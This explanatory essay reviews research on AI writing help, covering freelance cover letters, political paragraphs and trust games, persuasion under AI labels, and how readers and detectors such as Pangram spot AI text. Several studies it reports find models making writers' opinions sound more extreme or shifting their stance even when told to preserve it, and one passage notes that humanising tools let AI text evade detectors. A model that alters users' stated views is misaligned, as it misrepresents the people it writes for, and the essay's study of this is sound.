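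The mechanism resembles the version of the example in which Rosa has a better offer elsewhere. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more able workers also tend to need higher pay to take a job. Without informative letters, employers choose more by how much pay workers ask for, and those who ask for the least tend to be less able. Able workers who need high pay lose most, and employers hire them 24% less often. Profiles do little to help employers identify these workers, because the characteristics shown there explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

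These figures depend on how Galdin and Silbert estimated ability. They inferred it from workers' bids and the effort they put into applying, rather than from coding tests, so a brilliant programmer who hates writing letters could count as weak. They also simulated a market in which letters are worthless, whereas real letters still had some value in 2024. The 19% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit for this market than as a measurement of what has happened.

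### What employers looked at instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied employers' actual decisions on the same platform, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They compared freelancers whose membership included the new button with those whose membership didn't. The button made letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously sent generic ones. It also seems to have raised an applicant's chance of hearing from the employer by about 5%, but that estimate is fragile because it assumes the two groups' chances would otherwise have changed in the same way.

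Meanwhile, tailoring a letter became less valuable. The link between tailoring and hearing from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with getting the job disappeared. Employers couldn't see who had used the button, and the link with hearing back weakened by 36% even for letters written without it. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT instead. Employers now gave the rest, like Rosa, less credit for their own work.

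Employers relied more on work history. The link between an applicant's reputation score and hearing from the employer became 22% stronger. This is bad for newcomers, the same kind of people the grammar tool helped in 2021. Employers who had recently hired for similar jobs also discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't (51% compared with 29%), perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

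Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that employers filled, whereas pay fell in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Reviews may have given employers some of the information that letters used to provide, or five months may have been too short for pay to adjust. Reviews could be much less useful in a market for first jobs, where few applicants have any work history.

### Whether recruiters reject AI-written applications

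In *Where Employers Draw the Line on the Use of AI in Hiring*, a May 2025 survey by the résumé-writing company TopResume, 19.6% of recruiters said they would reject a candidate with an AI-generated résumé or cover letter. A third of hiring managers said they could spot an AI-generated résumé in under 20 seconds.

Recruiters who assess actual letters seem less strict and much less perceptive. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students in the Netherlands write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, with or without ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded each letter without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The letters were competition entries and not quite real applications, but the recruiters could ask to be put in touch with promising students.

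ChatGPT raised the overall grade of students' application letters by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly by improving the opening and closing. It didn't clearly improve the passage about the applicant's motivation, which mattered most for getting an interview. It removed more than a third of the language errors but introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the students who had used it.

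That null result is weak evidence, because an experiment with 137 students would easily miss an improvement as small as the 8% in the résumé experiment. The students also had less to gain from corrections, since without ChatGPT they made about 2.8 errors per 100 words, compared with 8.0 for the jobseekers without the grammar tool. IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026) presents the finding as new research, but the students used GPT-3.5 in spring 2024, and a current model might well write a better passage on motivation.

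In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Some were told which letters had involved ChatGPT, while others knew only that some had. Knowing which ones made no difference to the grades on average. But recruiters who knew which letters were unaided gave the best unaided letters higher grades and were more willing to interview the applicants who wrote them. This would be expected if writing signals ability, because a good letter becomes evidence of ability again once the reader knows that no model wrote it. Outside an experiment, though, any applicant can claim to have written without AI.

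Both groups of recruiters were thinking about AI, so the comparison can't show how someone who wasn't would react to learning that an applicant had used it. An average can also hide opposite reactions, as in the hiring task by Reif, Larrick and Soll, where managers' choices depended on how much they used AI themselves.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked recruiters to guess which letters had involved ChatGPT, and the recruiters did no better than chance. A recruiter who guessed this poorly and rejected every suspicious letter would reject unaided writers at the same rate as AI users.

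Direct evidence on real rejections is scarce. On Freelancer.com, tailoring lost more of its value in letters made with the button than in other letters (70% compared with 36%), so employers may have recognised some of the letters made with it. But access to the button seems to have slightly raised applicants' chances of hearing back, which would be unlikely if many employers had been rejecting such letters outright. A University of Michigan field experiment should provide a better test, because it uses applications for real research assistant jobs and varies actual and perceived AI use separately. Its AEA RCT Registry entry, *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, lists it as in development, with no results yet.

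### Applicants writing in a second language

Whether AI help hides differences between applicants depends on whom it helps most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a cover letter or business pitch as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + luck

Suppose an expert's letter would score 7 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, both score 8 and the employer can't tell the applicants apart by their letters. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from 2 points to 4, and the letters become better evidence of expertise.

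Cowgill and colleagues asked 343 people to write cover letters or start-up pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. The participants wrote each text alone and then revised it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which texts had involved ChatGPT, judged how likely each writer was to have relevant experience. Their errors were 4–9% larger for the texts revised with ChatGPT, and they became more interested in paying for other evidence, such as a background check.

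The effect was reversed for writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT improved the experts' texts more than the novices', and evaluators judged expertise more accurately. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with weak general English can still steer ChatGPT well if they know the English terms of their trade, an advantage novices lack.

This supports the clarity view for these applicants. If an employer only needs working code, mistakes in a good programmer's English are misleading, and correcting them helps both sides. But the same correction hides a weakness the employer needs to know about if the job involves writing to English-speaking customers.

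In the 2021 résumé experiment, the results of correction were less encouraging. More than 80% of the jobseekers came from countries where English isn't the main native language. The grammar tool improved their spelling more than that of other jobseekers, but it raised both groups' chances of finding work by similar proportions, roughly 7–8%. Even with the tool, jobseekers from non-English-speaking countries were only about half as likely to find work as those from English-speaking countries. Second-language applicants also risk being falsely suspected of using AI when they write without it.

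### What applicants can still gain

Refusing AI help doesn't protect applicants from the loss of the signal, since employers on Freelancer.com also gave less weight to letters written without the AI button. Editing the AI's draft seems to help, but freelancers sent over three quarters of the letters made with the button within a minute of pressing it. When the same person spent about three minutes longer on a letter, their chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. People may take more care over jobs that suit them, so editing probably accounts for only part of this difference.

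Those minutes are probably best spent adding details the model doesn't have, such as why the applicant wants this particular job, or a link to similar work for a client the employer can contact. Other applicants using the same tool can't easily copy these, and employers now rely more on evidence such as a past client's word.

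## Political opinions written with AI

A cover letter mainly has to make its writer look capable, but a letter to a newspaper or a post about a new tax also has to show what the writer thinks and how strongly. AI help may therefore also backfire by giving readers the wrong idea of the writer's opinion, even if they admire her.

Surveys such as Pew's, which included a question on candidates' speeches, measure how people say they would react if they knew about the AI, so they can't show whether AI help backfires when readers don't know. The best evidence on those readers comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with nearly 23,000 adults in the UK. That may make it the most thorough blind comparison for any kind of writing.

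### One opinion, two paragraphs

The main study took place in the summer of 2025. It had 1,501 writers, whose age, gender and race roughly matched those of the UK population. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the procedure went like this:

1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).
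2. They listed at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words explaining their opinion.
4. An AI model produced its own paragraph from just one of these: the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph.
5. The writer edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
6. The writer chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said they liked both equally.

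The three inputs roughly match the one-line request, the notes and the full draft that Maya could have given a model for her email. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. All three now have much better successors.

Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and edited it in only 23%, even though the researchers had asked them to edit it until it matched their views. Some of the unedited paragraphs may already have matched. But nobody was going to send these texts to a real newspaper or friend, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more carefully if their writing had real consequences.

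Another 10,017 people then each read ten paragraphs and answered 29 questions about every one, covering the quality of the text and the writer's opinions, personality, emotions and background. The researchers didn't mention AI to these readers. About ten people rated each paragraph. Every writer had written one paragraph alone and one with AI on the same proposition, so differences between people who like using AI and people who don't can't explain the results.

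With AI help, writers seemed to readers clearer, more confident, more knowledgeable and more positive. Readers also thought they were more educated and more likely to come from a privileged background. But the writers also seemed more extreme in their opinions and less open to changing them.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI wasn't mainly helping people express strong convictions they would otherwise have expressed weakly, because that should have made the impressions more accurate.

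The writers also didn't want some of these changes. When asked what they would accept from AI, they were happiest to seem clearer and more relevant, and least happy to seem more extreme or less open-minded. About seven in ten objected to seeming more extreme.

### Why mild opinions come out stronger

Röttger and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that sound confident and well informed. Another, simpler cause is probably that users don't tell the model about their doubts. If someone says only that she supports a higher fuel tax and gives two reasons, the model writes a paragraph with reasons on one side only.

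Newer models have the same tendency. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had models write arguments on 112 debate topics from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A second copy of the model read each argument and guessed the position behind it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the second copy correctly identified the strong positions at least 98% of the time, but "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" 14%. Its usual mistake was to read a moderate position as a strong one.

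These numbers probably overstate the problem for human readers, because the model that read the texts may also exaggerate the positions in them. Liu and colleagues compared the model with human readers on one topic, and the results suggested that both the writing and the reading introduced errors. They had no human writers for comparison, and a person told only to "agree" might write something just as one-sided. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more time to reason helped a lot, but their figures imply that about 30% of moderate positions still came out as strong ones.

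A smaller experiment seems to suggest the opposite. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM however they liked. Those who had it write much of the essay were nearly 70% more likely to end up neutral on the question. Only 27 people used it that heavily, and they chose to, so they may have cared less about the answer.

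Both results could easily be right. The British writers gave the model a position to argue for, whereas the Americans could ask it the question and use its answer, which may well have been balanced. In both cases, the model, rather than the writer, determined how firmly the text argued. Depending on what the writer typed, the text could make someone with strong views look undecided or someone with mild views look like an activist.

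Asking for less help reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave models essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the essays' meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

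Models can also change which way a text leans. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested models from five families by having them draft and improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. All of the models shifted the opinions in the posts, even when instructed to preserve them. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that the models tended to lean the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. AI help might therefore make a supporter of the death penalty sound milder than she is and an opponent sound firmer.

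### A game with real money

Readers risk nothing when they give ratings, so Röttger and colleagues also tested whether AI help changes what readers do. In June 2026 they had 802 new readers play a trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Each reader got 20p and a paragraph, and decided how much of the money to pass to the paragraph's author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive triple that amount and could then return any amount, including nothing.

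Suppose a reader passes on 10p. The author gets 30p, and if she returns half, the reader ends up with 25p. If she returns nothing, the reader is left with 10p. Passing money on is therefore sensible only if the reader expects the author to be fair, which makes the amount a reasonable measure of trust. (The authors weren't really playing. Everyone got back one and a half times what they had passed on, but readers didn't know that when they decided.)

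Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average, or about 8% of the stake. AI help also made writers seem more extreme, which might have made readers trust them less, but seeming clear, competent and positive apparently mattered more.

Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading paragraphs about them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the unassisted ones did. A difference that small hardly matters in a single letter to a friend, but it could help a campaign that sends a million letters.

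For each pair of paragraphs in the main study, the researchers averaged the size of AI's effect on readers' impressions across 20 ratings. Both experiments used the 200 pairs with the largest average effects and the 200 with the smallest.

| Paragraph pairs | Extra trust with AI help (out of 20p) | Extra persuasion with AI help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.56p | 1.41 |
| AI changed impressions little | 0.58p | No clear difference |
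| AI changed impressions a lot | 2.49p | 2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the gains come specifically from AI that distorts, not from AI help in general. The data don't establish this, because the 20 ratings included clarity and knowledge, so the pairs that changed most are also the ones in which AI improved the writing most. If a model turns a muddled paragraph into a good one, the pair counts as highly distorted, but readers have reason to find the second version more convincing because it is better written. The pattern fits both the idea that false impressions increase trust and the idea that good writing does.

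To separate the effect of clarity from the effect of seeming extreme, a study would need versions of a paragraph that are equally clear but differ in how extreme the writer seems. The selection also excluded every pair in which the writer clearly preferred their own text, so the gains apply to AI text that people would be content to send.

### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Röttger and colleagues tested whether warning writers that AI can make them seem more extreme would change their preference for the AI text. They recruited 669 new writers, most of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One version of the message said that AI can make a text seem clearer and more relevant, another that it can make the writer seem more extreme and less open-minded, and a third mentioned all four effects. Writers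 still preferred the AI text whichever message they saw.

They may have valued the clarity more than they minded the extremity. They may also have thought that the paragraph in front of them, at least, was fine. A writer can easily miss this problem because she knows her own reservations and can read them into a text that doesn't mention them.

In a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers next tried adding 113 words to the model's prompt. The added text explained that AI help makes writers look more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and it told the model not to distort the writer's position. This produced no statistically clear reduction in the effect.

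A method called reranking worked better. The researchers trained two models on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts where readers would place the writer of an AI paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100, and the other predicts from the writer's bullet points where they would have placed her if she had written the paragraph herself. The AI then writes several candidate paragraphs, and the system gives each one a penalty:

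excess = distance of the candidate from 50 − distance of the writer's own text from 50

penalty = 0.688 × excess, if the candidate is more extreme than the writer

penalty = 0.448 × size of the shortfall, if the candidate is more moderate

The writer sees the candidate with the lowest penalty. For example, suppose readers would place her own paragraph at 70, where 50 is the middle. A candidate at 78 is 8 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 5.5. A candidate at 60 is 10 points too moderate but gets a penalty of 4.5, so the system picks it. Being too extreme gets a heavier weight because more writers objected to looking too extreme than too moderate.

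Reranking cut the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But with reranking, writers clearly preferred the AI paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without it. Reranking also reduced some of what they liked, shrinking the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each and the gain in apparent knowledge by 17%.

Röttger and colleagues think these effects are hard to separate because readers form the impressions together. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Changing "I think the tax might help in some cities" to "the tax will help our cities", for example, makes the sentence shorter, surer and more extreme at once.

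They reasonably worry that developers will have little incentive to offer a tool that users like less. Still, losing about a quarter of the added clarity to remove more than half of the added extremity looks like a good trade for a writer who wants to be understood. But the method is less dependable for an individual writer than these averages suggest, because its predictions of how readers would see a writer's own paragraph were off by about 9 points on average.

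Ordinary users can't do any of this in a chat window, so they have to find other ways to keep their own voice. In the main study, the model added the most extremity when it worked from bullet points, so a writer who cares about nuance should probably write the paragraph before giving it to the model.

### Persuading readers who know about the AI

None of the readers in these studies knew that AI had been used, so the gains in trust and persuasion might disappear if they did, though the evidence suggests that most of the gain in persuasion would remain.

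The main experiment comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies that people rarely discuss, because few people would have firm views on them. They used GPT-4o to write all the messages and corrected the factual errors by hand. They told some readers that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

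Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the AI label made no clear difference to that increase, to how accurate people found the message, or to whether they would share it.

Of the readers who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, so comparing the two labels is a better test of how knowing that AI wrote a message affects persuasion. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to 2.9 points, or about 30% of the average change, so the AI label could still make messages modestly less persuasive. Older readers did seem to be about 3 points less persuaded when the label named AI rather than a human.

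There are two other reasons for caution. The label described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than "written with ChatGPT". The experiment also had no comparison group that read something irrelevant, so part of the 9.74 points may come from asking people the same question twice. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that did include such a group, found effects of only 2 to 4 points, though it used models from 2022 and tested more divisive policies.

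Bai and colleagues' findings may also help explain why labels matter so little. About 94% of their readers thought that a person had written the AI messages. Readers saw the supposed writers as better informed, more logical and less angry than the ordinary people who wrote the other messages, but also as less original and less inclined to tell stories. A fact or a piece of reasoning is about as useful whoever supplies it, but a personal story such as "My mother lost her house" depends on who tells it, so an AI label would presumably do more damage to a message that relied on one.

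Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as AI and by 12.6 points without a label. The study ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did make it less persuasive, so people seem to discount a message more for its intent to persuade than for coming from an AI. In a signed opinion letter, that intent is already obvious.

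### Persuasion, trust and liking

AI labels may not be harmless in politics. A reader can accept an argument without thinking any better of the person who made it, and labels seem to affect these two judgments differently.

Palmer and Spirling asked people to choose the stronger of two arguments about US politics, one written by a person and the other by a model. The AI arguments did at least as well as the human ones when the judges didn't know which was which, but the judges preferred the human ones when they knew. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people think a text about universal basic income was less accurate but had no effect on their support for the policy.

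Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that viewers also trusted a political advertisement less when it carried an AI disclaimer, even if it contained nothing made by AI. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants conducted the research, and consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, so this result needs independent replication.

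Political parties may face less risk of a backlash. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, surveyed over 7,600 Americans across three preregistered studies. People disliked AI in campaigns, especially deceptive uses, but a party that used AI deceptively lost no significant favour with its supporters, its opponents or independents. Respondents instead wanted stricter regulation of AI. This seems at odds with Pew's finding on candidates' speeches. However, opinions of the two big American parties are hard to change by any means, and voters who are new to a council candidate know much less about the candidate to weigh against the use of AI.

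Private individuals are in an even weaker position. The messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues had no named human sender, so readers had no one to judge. But readers knew that JT was behind the social media post about remote work, and they trusted JT less if they learned that AI had helped. That loss of trust matters to people who need the same readers to believe them again, such as a columnist or a parent who has to work with the same school governors next year. Someone who wants votes for a cycle lane and will never meet the readers can mostly ignore it.

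### Being taken for someone else

The penalties in the earlier sections arise when readers learn that a writer used AI. But AI help changed how readers saw a writer's opinions even when nobody had mentioned AI to them. These readers had no reason to complain, since they thought the writer was clear, capable and trustworthy.

Suppose Priya, a nurse, mildly favours charging drivers to enter the town centre. She would like an exemption for night-shift workers and could be talked out of the idea. She gives an AI model two reasons for the charge and posts the text it writes on a neighbourhood page, where it gets a good response. The local campaign invites her to speak, a councillor counts her as a firm supporter, and a neighbour who drives for a living decides there is no point discussing it with her. All three reasonably conclude from the post that she supports the charge more firmly than she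 does.

The mistake about background more often helps the writer. Most people would be glad to seem better educated, and Röttger and colleagues note that researchers have praised this effect of AI help as a way of reducing inequality. But the mistake can hurt when the writer's circumstances are the point of the letter. A tenant who writes to her MP about rents may be worth listening to mainly because she is struggling to pay hers. If her letter sounds like a comfortable professional's, the MP may take it for a general opinion about housing policy.

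One post usually does little harm. The average shift was a few points on a long scale, and friends who know Priya will correct for it. Many such shifts could matter more in total, because an MP who reads a thousand AI-assisted letters may conclude that constituents are more extreme and better off than they are. That harm falls on other people, so each writer has little reason to avoid it.

A note disclosing the use of AI might even help Priya. Readers who learned that AI had helped with John's apology stopped treating it as evidence of his warmth, and readers of her post might likewise treat it as weaker evidence of how strongly she feels, though Röttger and colleagues didn't test this. Without such a note, only Priya can spot the error. Her surest check is to ask someone who doesn't know her views to read the post and guess where she stands on a scale from 0 to 100.

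## Whether readers recognise AI-written text, and what they do then

Priya's neighbours didn't know about the AI, so they couldn't hold it against her. People who read AI-written emails in experiments rarely suspected anything either. Many readers of software blogs, however, say they spot AI writing quickly and stop reading. That makes these blogs a good test of whether undisclosed AI help backfires, especially since many of their readers use language models every day and can easily close the page.

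### What developers say they do

Cynthia Dunlop, who writes about technical blogging, asked 668 people how they respond when a tech blog post seems AI-written. Of these, 78% said they stop reading at once, 71% avoid the author in future, and 57% downvote the post if they can. Nearly all (98%) preferred an author's own writing, with its awkward phrasing and grammar slips, to a version a model had polished.

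Dunlop shared her anonymous survey on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn. She aimed it at developers but couldn't check who answered, and people who can't stand AI writing had the most reason to respond. So the true share of tech readers who leave at once is probably well below 78%. The 98% is also doubtful, because respondents weren't shown any text. In the blind comparisons of political paragraphs, readers found the AI-assisted versions clearer than the writers' own.

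In *The revolt of the reader* (The Observation Deck, 2026), Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, uses Dunlop's figures to argue that AI makes public writing "ineffective". He says readers can "absolutely tell" when a model wrote a text, and that they care. He argues that public writing exists only to serve its readers, so a writer who drives them away has wasted the effort, whatever else one thinks of AI. He compares AI writing to spam. Once filters could catch most spam, the label became so damaging that legitimate companies grew careful with bulk email. He thinks good detectors could have the same effect on AI writing.

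Cantrill answers the complaint that Dunlop's respondents selected themselves by arguing that people who are active on social media are also the most likely to share a post. This is a good point about blogs that get their traffic from link-sharing sites, where a few early votes can decide how many people see a post. It is less relevant to documentation that people find through a search engine.

Oxide has turned the argument into a rule that the AI detector Pangram should report a blog post, press release or social media post as entirely human-written before the company publishes it. Staff must write the text themselves and make sure it doesn't read as though a model wrote it. Oxide accepts that they may occasionally have to rework their own sentences to pass, though it considers this highly unlikely. Staff may still use models to comment on finished drafts and to generate operational documents,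 whose readers want correct information and don't much care who wrote it. The Rust Project, which develops a programming language, similarly allows private use of a model but lists unsolicited model output shown to other people as "likely banned".

Readers have also coined an abbreviation for refusing to read AI-written text, "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read"), modelled on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces the term to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, when a developer's blog post with that title reached the front page of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. The developer asked why anyone should read what somebody else couldn't be bothered to write. Furze points out that refusing to read such text is hard on careful users. A writer may give the model her own notes, reject most of its suggestions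 and rewrite the rest, but readers can't see that work in the finished text.

Breck's more practical complaint, in *I Don't Want to Read What You Didn't Write* (2026), is that someone who has prompted a model knows the background and can skim the output for the useful parts, while everyone else has to read every line to find out what matters. He does not object to all AI help. For an academic paper, he had a model check his paragraphs against the source code, complete his citations, find grammar mistakes and write the abstract, which he used unchanged.

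In *Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts*, Dunlop's companion survey of 181 people, the most common reasons developers gave for using AI were getting past the blank page, publishing more often and saving time. Someone who would otherwise have published nothing has no readers to lose, but using AI can still damage their reputation.

For everyone else, the immediate loss depends on how many readers suspect AI in the first place:

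share of readers lost = share who suspect AI × share of those who then leave

If 78% of readers who suspect AI wrote a post leave, the author loses 23% of the audience when 30% of readers suspect it, and about three quarters when nearly all do. So Cantrill's conclusion depends mainly on his claim that readers can tell.

### Who can tell

The best evidence that some readers can recognise AI-written text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by a human or by AI. Half of the articles came from American publications such as the New York Times, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

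Four of the nine readers rarely or never wrote with language models. In a first batch of 60 articles, they identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is barely better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The five who often wrote with models identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 3% of the human ones.

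These five judged 300 articles in all. Some were by o1-pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and some were AI text that had been "humanised", meaning rewritten to escape detection. Their majority vote was wrong about one article.

A blog reader judges alone, however, and the five experts were less reliable individually than when they voted together. One wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles in one batch as AI-written. Another, who took informal writing as a sign of a human author, identified only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 humanised ones. Across all 300 articles, a single expert identified an average of 87% of the AI texts and wrongly labelled 5.6% of the human ones as AI-written.

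The experts' advantage came largely from knowing which clues to use. People without much experience took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected models to make more grammatical errors than human writers, when models make fewer. The experts knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where models vary the verb.

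Later research on other readers gives little evidence that readers in general can recognise AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts, and their average scores for human and AI texts were almost the same (d = 0.04). Reading for a living doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did no better than chance when judging research abstracts.

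Admissions officers at an American master's programme did somewhat better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had five of them rate how likely it was that AI had written each of up to 100 real essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as the likelier machine product about 70% of the time. (The researchers relied on the detector GPTZero to decide which essays were which, so its mistakes affect this figure.)

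Experience with AI prose seems to help readers recognise it more than experience with the subject does. Developers who use models all day are probably closer to Russell and colleagues' experts than to the average news reader, so Cantrill may well be right about his own circle. But readers easily overestimate this skill, because someone who catches only the clumsiest AI posts never finds out about the ones they missed and can believe they catch everything.

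It is also unclear how often even experts would recognise lighter help from AI. In Russell and colleagues' experiments, the models wrote each article from scratch, and the experts' job was to look for AI writing. If a model only reworded a developer's draft, someone skimming the post may not notice.

### How detectors work and how accurate they are

If readers can't tell, they can paste the text into a detector. A detector such as Pangram is a neural network that learns from examples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) and a test by Epoch AI outline the training, which works roughly like this:

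1. The developers collect texts by people.
2. They have language models write a close match for each one.
3. They train the network to tell the two kinds apart. Because the matching texts are so similar in content, it has to learn differences in wording and structure.
4. They run it on more human texts, find those it mistakes for AI, and use these hard cases in further training.

A detector gives each text a score and labels it AI-written if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, such as 0.5%, then choose the detector that catches the most AI text within that limit.

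Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 200 human blog passages and missed at most 1% of any model's blog passages. RoBERTa, an older free detector, wrongly flagged 65% of the human blog passages. These results somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on the same passages.

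Epoch AI's test is newer and used the detectors' default settings. It covered 495 human passages by 99 well-known authors from before 2022, and passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote some of these from a short prompt and others in imitation of an author whose work they had just read. The results for blog writing were:

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed (short prompt) | AI passages missed (imitating an author) |
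|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 6 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 2 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 19 of 99 |

Imitation worked better in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or more. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on the 495 human passages, but their true error rate on human writing could still be about 0.6%, or slightly higher because each author supplied five passages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and also ranked Pangram first, while Originality.ai was more likely to flag human text.

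The detectors are much less useful for telling how someone used AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. The researchers then asked a model to improve each abstract's prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero 38%, even though people had done the research and written the originals. The prompt allowed more than grammar correction, so the rates could be lower for light proofreading.

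But when Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through a humanising tool, both detectors caught at most 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust to a different tool, so the result depends on the tool and the version. At worst, a developer who openly has a model tidy her own draft is more likely to fail a check like Oxide's than someone who generates a whole post and disguises it. Cantrill's spam analogy is weaker if the people most determined to fool readers are also the hardest to catch.

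### The common tells

Most readers look for a tell, meaning a word, punctuation mark or sentence pattern that they take as a sign of AI writing, rather than using a detector. The Pew Research Center study that found signs of AI on one in ten web pages also counted some of these tells. For the study, Samuel Bestvater ran an open version of the detector Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages, in samples of 10,000 from January 2021 to July 2026. In the latest sample, over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out showed signs of AI. That estimate is rougher than the one-in-ten figure because only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those were presumably false alarms.

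Pew counted how often four tells appear per 10,000 words on pages published since ChatGPT's release:

| Tell | Early 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve", "crucial", "tapestry" and "vibrant" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

These averages suggest that no single tell is much use for judging one post. The "not just X" pattern appears about once in 4,200 words, so most posts won't contain it, whoever wrote them. An Oxford comma appears about once in 180 words, but plenty of people learned to use it at school.

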